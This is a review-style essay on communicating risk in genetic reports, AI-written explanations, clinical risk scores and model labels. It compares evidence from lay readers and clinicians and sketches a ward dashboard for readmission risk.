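Genetic reports are harder to understand than a single risk, because the reader also has to know what the test did not look for. If a home test checks only some of the variants that cause a hereditary cancer, a negative result does not rule out the others.

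People who have used these tests generally say they understood them. In *Test-takers' perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk*, 20 participants called the company's information clear. Others had not realized how serious the risks were, or felt shocked and unprepared when the results arrived. These interviews measure whether people felt they understood, and people can feel that way even when they have misunderstood.

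Studies that asked factual questions also found good comprehension, but mostly among people likely to do well. *The Patient in Precision Medicine*, a systematic review, describes four. One recruited participants through the lead researcher's contacts on a social network, another questioned people who had already signed up for a home test, and a third used volunteers from a medical research collection. The fourth had a more representative sample but used a report the researchers had written, so it provides little evidence about the wording of commercial reports.

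Recchia, Chiappi and colleagues (2019), in *Creating genetic reports that are understood by nonspecialists*, followed a sounder procedure for reports on carriers of cystic fibrosis, who are healthy but can pass the disease on. They interviewed 30 people in three rounds, fixed the problems each round uncovered, and then tested the new reports against ones in current use with 193 people. *Assessing the Impact of Simplified Language on a Patient-Facing Pharmacogenetic Report* also used interviews to find out why people made mistakes about how their genes affect their response to drugs. But it tested only the simplified report, so it shows how well people understood the new wording but not how much the simplification helped.

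### Remembering a risk and believing it

*Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that gave people an estimate of their own cancer risk. Immediately after receiving it, more than 80% could recall the number, but fewer than half believed that it was their risk. Most of those who doubted it thought their real risk was higher.

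Many of these people would have passed a comprehension test. Some may have had good reasons for their doubts, such as a family history that the calculator ignored, and others may just have felt unlucky. A list of the calculator's inputs might help them judge whether their doubts are justified, which the number alone does not.

Fear of causing distress seems a poor reason to withhold a risk estimate. Bayne and colleagues found that the information either reduced worry, anxiety and depression or had no effect on them. *Psychological impact of providing women with personalised 10-year breast cancer risk estimates* reports that women who had received their estimates were less anxious than women still waiting for theirs, but slightly more worried about cancer. Waiting for a result can cause anxiety, so the comparison may understate any anxiety the estimates caused. Only 36% of the women returned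 the questionnaire, and the most distressed may have been among those who did not.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

Designers sometimes fear that people will stop trusting a number if they learn it is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this with published statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one experiment, about 1,120 people read a short text containing a number, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. They then rated how uncertain and reliable the number was, and how trustworthy the writers were.

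Readers noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The version they saw explained about 20% of the variation in how uncertain they thought the number was, a large effect for a few added words or figures.

In two follow-up studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that a general admission of uncertainty reduced trust in the information more than a numerical range did. The admission reduced trust in the source in only one of the studies. The paper attributes the loss of trust to people's dislike of unknown risks, and advises against phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure". Unlike a range, such a phrase doesn't show how wrong the number could be.

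These experiments concerned facts about the world, and people may react differently to a range around their own risk. The man's calculator might show "12%, but it could be anywhere from 8% to 17%". Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons of such displays, mostly between a single number and a range or graph. In five, showing the uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and the rest showed no difference. The reviewers consider these results too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

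If 12% is the best estimate, the range should make the man less sure of it without making his risk seem higher, so finding no difference in perceived risk is not necessarily a failure. The five results in which the range raised perceived risk may mean that some readers focus on its upper end. In one study that fits this explanation, a wide interval made the risk seem higher than a single number did, but a narrow interval did not.

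Ranges may also make a report slightly harder to use. Three findings give weak evidence that people answer questions about a probability better when they see only one number. In the most credible of these, people who saw a range had to report its maximum, which is harder than repeating a single number, so the result doesn't show that they misunderstood the range.

Reminding people that "we cannot predict the future of any one person" had no effect on perceived risk or worry in the three findings on such explanations. The review grades these findings as moderate evidence in one place and weak in another. It includes only five findings on whether uncertainty affects trust in a health message, too few for a conclusion, so the claim that ranges do not reduce trust rests mainly on the experiments with other statistics.

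### Reports written by AI

Many patients now ask an AI to explain their results. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* points out that general chatbots cannot see a person's medical history, which is one reason to build an assistant into the portal. With access to that history, the man's assistant could tell him whether his liver result was new.

In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, 21 people without medical training rated the original reports 1.5 out of 5 for understandability, and gave versions rewritten by three language models from 2024 an average of 4.1 to 4.4. Half of the readers had an academic degree and most were under 50, so an older group might have found the rewritten reports harder to understand.

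A rating of this kind cannot reveal an error, because if the model changed "no sign of a tumour" to "a small tumour", the sentence would be just as easy to understand. Patients could not detect the change without the original report, and might not understand the original if they had it. A link from each sentence to its source would therefore help patients less than doctors, unless the linked passage is also in plain language.

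*Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* describes a more cautious approach, in which the AI reads a patient's record and suggests questions to ask the doctor. A wrong answer from the AI could lead the patient to skip the appointment, while a badly chosen question wastes only a minute of it. The patient also brings any uncertainty to the doctor, who can resolve it.

Villavicencio and colleagues ran the closest test of uncertainty displays and links with lay readers, and found that neither gave people much protection against an AI's wrong answers. Their questions were about medicine in general, whereas a patient reading a summary of his own records can catch some mistakes without a link, because he knows that he has never had a heart operation or that penicillin gives him a rash. But he wouldn't know his liver test result, so he would have to open the original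 to catch a wrong number.

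## Whether consumer report designs work for clinicians

A design that helps a patient understand a risk at home may be of little use to a nurse, because she reads it under different conditions. The 58-year-old man with a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke has one report, which he can read twice and ask his doctor about next week. He mainly wants to know what the figure means for him. A nurse with 28 patients may look at each score for five seconds. She already knows how the patients looked that morning and has to decide whom to see next.

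### What should carry over and what may not

Consumers and clinicians both need to know what period a risk covers, but clinicians can confuse periods more easily because a ward screen may show several scores. COMPOSER predicts sepsis over the next four hours, while the invented deterioration score covers 24. If a patient's risk is the same in every hour, a 20% risk over 24 hours is equivalent to about 4% over four hours. A nurse can't compare figures from two such systems unless the screen shows the period each one covers.

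A clear denominator should also help both. If the nurse understands that about 20 of every 100 patients with this score will deteriorate, she will expect the other 80 to stay well and may be less inclined to dismiss the system after a few false alarms. But she doesn't need the denominator printed beside every patient, because it never changes. The "1 in X" format would work badly for her when she compares patients in a column, because a larger number means a lower risk ("1 in 8" is a lower risk than "1 in 5").

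A decision threshold on a ward dashboard is the equivalent of a harm anchor on a laboratory report. It could help a nurse interpret a score quickly, but a nurse who reads a 15% threshold as the border between safe and unsafe may neglect a patient at 14%, whose risk is nearly the same as that of a patient at 16%.

Reassuring wording is riskier on a ward than at home. "Most people recover well" may spare someone reading a report at home needless worry, and if it misleads them, they usually still have time to ask someone. On a ward dashboard, the same sentence could delay a check that a deteriorating patient needs within the hour.

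A single category such as "low risk" discards information that clinicians use. If the label changes at 15%, a patient whose risk has risen from 3% to 14% overnight has the same label as one who has stayed at 2%. Clinicians in interviews asked for trends more than anything else, and this label would hide them. It would also give a doctor no figure to combine with her own estimate. Long explanations are also a poor fit, because nobody on a busy ward has time to read them.

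### Natural frequencies for doctors

The best-known test of a frequency format with doctors dates from 1998. The psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. Each doctor solved four problems, two stated in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. The doctors got 10% of the problems right with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies.

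The difference is large, and it shows that medical training doesn't remove the difficulty lay people have with these problems. But even in the easier format, the doctors got more than half of the problems wrong, and they were doing written exercises rather than deciding how to treat patients.

The benefit of natural frequencies doesn't carry over to a risk score, which has already combined the information for the doctor, but they could help explain an alert. For the Oregon hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, a training leaflet could describe 1,000 visits, 71 of them with sepsis. At the threshold that Wong and colleagues tested, the alert flags about 164 patients, of whom 43 have sepsis and 121 do not, and it misses the other 28 cases. Staff could see from these figures how often to expect a false alarm and that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis. The leaflet would not help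 them decide which of the 164 alerts to doubt, because the figures are the same for all of them.

### AI advice on skin images for doctors and the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same four kinds of AI support on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives the same main results as the preprint.

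Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. About half judged each image before seeing the advice, and the rest saw the advice from the start.

The two groups had different tasks. Members of the public decided whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it.

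| Support shown to the public | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written explanations cited ambiguous features, such as a slight asymmetry, as evidence for the AI's diagnosis more often than they described features absent from the image, which they seldom did. Readers without medical training had no good way to judge whether the asymmetry mattered. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that these readers found vague or generic explanations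 more convincing.

On average, however, the public did best with the written explanation. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding the explanation would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Copying the AI on every image would have given an accuracy of 83%, higher than any group achieved. People who were never right when the AI was wrong were less accurate than the others before seeing its advice (65.8% against 72.5%), but about as accurate afterward.

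The average improvement can be a poor guide to safety here because most of it came from images of moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the images showed melanomas, so the overall gain of about 6 points implies that people became only about one point better at recognising the cancer.

The doctors had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image, with no patient history. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Doctors named the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and that figure rose by 21.5 percentage points when they used it.

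In the experiment MIT describes, clinicians' accuracy rose by an average of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation. MIT's statement that clinicians did best with only the prediction is true of these averages, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse with the explanation to 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives little reason either to remove written explanations from a tool for doctors or to add them to improve accuracy. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did better with an AI's step-by-step reasoning than with its diagnosis alone.

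Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and they conclude that expertise protected them. The experiment was a weak test of this, because the doctors would probably have got few of these images right without advice. The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 of each doctor's 12 images, or roughly 380 in total. If the doctors would have got 11.5% of those right on their own, wrong advice could have spoiled at most about 44 answers, spread over four kinds of support. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would not have changed the accuracy figure.

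To separate expertise from task difficulty, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as being right only on images where the AI was right. But a student who ignored the AI would also meet that definition if she failed to recognise the few diseases that the AI got wrong, so part of the difference could reflect knowledge rather than willingness to follow the AI. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is more cautious about the doctors and describes the persuasive effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

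Doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). Among the public, written explanations weakened that match when the AI was wrong. A closer match could be valuable even if doctors' first answers are no more accurate, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The share of doctors who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice and a written explanation first than when they made their own diagnosis first. But final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, which weakens the case for the recommendation. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists committed first and kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The recommendation would also be hard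 to follow on a ward, where the score is usually on the screen before the nurse reaches the bed.

### Tools that doctors and patients read together

Some risk tools serve both clinicians and patients. Predict, a free website developed in Cambridge, estimates how long women with early breast cancer are likely to survive after surgery, and how much their chances would improve with further treatment such as chemotherapy. Doctors use it with patients during consultations. It can present the same estimate as a table, a set of curves, a bar chart, text or icons, so a doctor who prefers the curves can switch to icons for a patient who finds the curves confusing.

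In 2021, George Farmer and colleagues described using surveys, focus groups and usability tests with clinicians and patients to redesign the Predict website. Those methods are good for finding displays that people misread or dislike, but they can't show whether doctors and patients made better choices with the new version. Predict also has an advantage over a ward dashboard because doctors and patients use it together, so the doctor can correct a patient's misunderstanding and the patient's questions may expose the doctor's.

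Predict's comparison of outcomes with and without treatment may be its most useful feature for a ward to borrow. A deterioration score gives only the risk. In the earlier example of patients whom staff treated early, the dashboard could show a risk of 20% without early treatment and 12% with it, which would help staff decide whether to treat early. Few hospitals could do this honestly, because they would need good evidence of how much early treatment helps patients with each score.

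Clinicians may need different figures from those given to the public, as reports on polygenic scores show. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants. A home test might report that a customer's score is higher than 95% of other people's, which is easy to understand but isn't enough for a doctor to decide on treatment. Suppose a score that high doubles the odds of heart disease, and doctors offer statins above a ten-year risk of 10%. Two customers with that score would get the same report from the home test. But if their other risk factors give them risks of 2% and 6%, the score raises those to about 4% and 11%, and a doctor would offer statins only to the second person.

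The GenoVA study, run by researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, gives patients and their primary care doctors polygenic results for six common diseases. It flags scores at which the odds of disease roughly double, and its researchers wrote separate materials for doctors and patients. Their 2022 article in *Nature Medicine* describes the laboratory test and how the results reach the clinic, but does not test whether doctors interpret the reports correctly.

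### A label for the model

Another design, based on food labels, describes the model rather than the patient. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label, using their hospital's sepsis model as the example. The label lists the outcome the model predicts, the patients it is meant for, the data it was trained on and how well it performed, followed by directions for use and warnings. The article presented the design but reported no test of whether clinicians who read such a label made different decisions.

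US regulators then required similar information on a much larger scale. A 2023 rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) made developers of certified record software disclose 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the requirement began in January 2025, and the attributes included who built and paid for the tool, its known limits, its validation and how its makers would monitor it. Users had to be able to read the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

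The requirement is about to end. ONC proposed abolishing it in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep it, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. Starting 28 December 2026, the rule removes every source-attribute requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

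The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* says that ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports of little engagement from clinical users. These reports are plausible, although the developers had an interest in making them because they bore the cost of the requirement. One would also expect little engagement with a label that is the same for every patient, since a nurse has no reason to reread a description of the model's training data at each bedside.

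The information on a model's label may be most useful to the committee that decides whether the hospital should buy the model, so low use by nurses doesn't show that it is useless. For example, a children's hospital could decide against a model because the label says it was never tested on patients under 18. Counting clicks on the ward would miss this benefit. Demonstrating it would require an experiment in which committees choose between good and bad models with and without the label.

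Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and the Legal 500 article advises them to review those agreements. A large hospital system may have enough bargaining power to insist on it, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer offers and is also less likely to have statisticians who could test the model.

### From a consumer card to a ward tile

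An invented example shows how much of a dashboard's design currently rests on evidence from lay readers. A hospital gives patients a card before bowel surgery. The card reads "12 in 100 people like you come back to hospital within 30 days of going home", above an array of 100 icons and the sentence "Most people recover well at home". The hospital now wants to show ward staff the same risk on the day a patient is due to leave. Staff arrange a home visit from a nurse if the risk of readmission is 10% or more, so they accept up to nine unneeded visits for each patient who would otherwise have come back.

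The ward's version could look like this:

```
READMISSION WITHIN 30 DAYS OF DISCHARGE

12%    plausible range 7% to 19%
Arrange a home visit at 10% or more

Haemoglobin 88 g/L, Monday 06:10        > open result
"Lives alone", nurse's note, Tuesday    > open note
```

Because 12% is above 10%, staff would normally arrange the visit. The range includes 10%, so a mistake in the inputs could change the decision, and a quick check may be worthwhile. The nurse can use the first link to check the haemoglobin result. If the patient had a blood transfusion on Monday afternoon, that result is out of date and her risk may be lower than the tile shows.

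The table marks each choice according to the studies described so far. "Untested" means that none of them isolated its effect.

| Choice | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "12%" in place of "12 in 100 people like you" | Tested only with lay readers | They judged the two equally likely |
| No icon array | Tested only with lay readers | Adding a full array to a frequency changed neither perceived risk nor worry |
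| Outcome and period in the heading | Untested | Two scores over different periods are easy to confuse |
| Range beside the risk | Tested only with lay readers | Results were inconsistent; nurses and planners often misread ranges in staffing forecasts |
| Threshold beside the risk | Tested only with lay readers | Harm anchors reduced urgency for near-normal laboratory results |
| No reassuring sentence | Untested | Clinicians missed more treatments when an AI abstained than without AI, which is only indirect evidence |
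| No written explanation | Tested with clinicians | Primary care doctors did not clearly gain from one; radiologists did |
| Two source links, with value and time | Untested | AICare let clinicians trace a score to test results, but combined this with several other features |

Only one design choice has been tested in an experiment with clinicians, and both relevant trials concerned diagnosis from images rather than a patient's future risk. The other choices may still be sound. Stating the period, for instance, adds only a few words and is unlikely to do harm, so a hospital could reasonably adopt it without a trial.

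The range is harder to justify without an experiment. Some staff may read "7% to 19%" as a forecast of how much the patient's risk will change before she leaves. Others may look only at the 19% and arrange a visit for anyone whose range extends above the threshold. Researchers could show nurses the same patients with and without the range and ask which patients need a home visit. If the range leads to visits for patients whose estimated risk is 6%, the hospital would do better to put it behind a link instead of on the tile.
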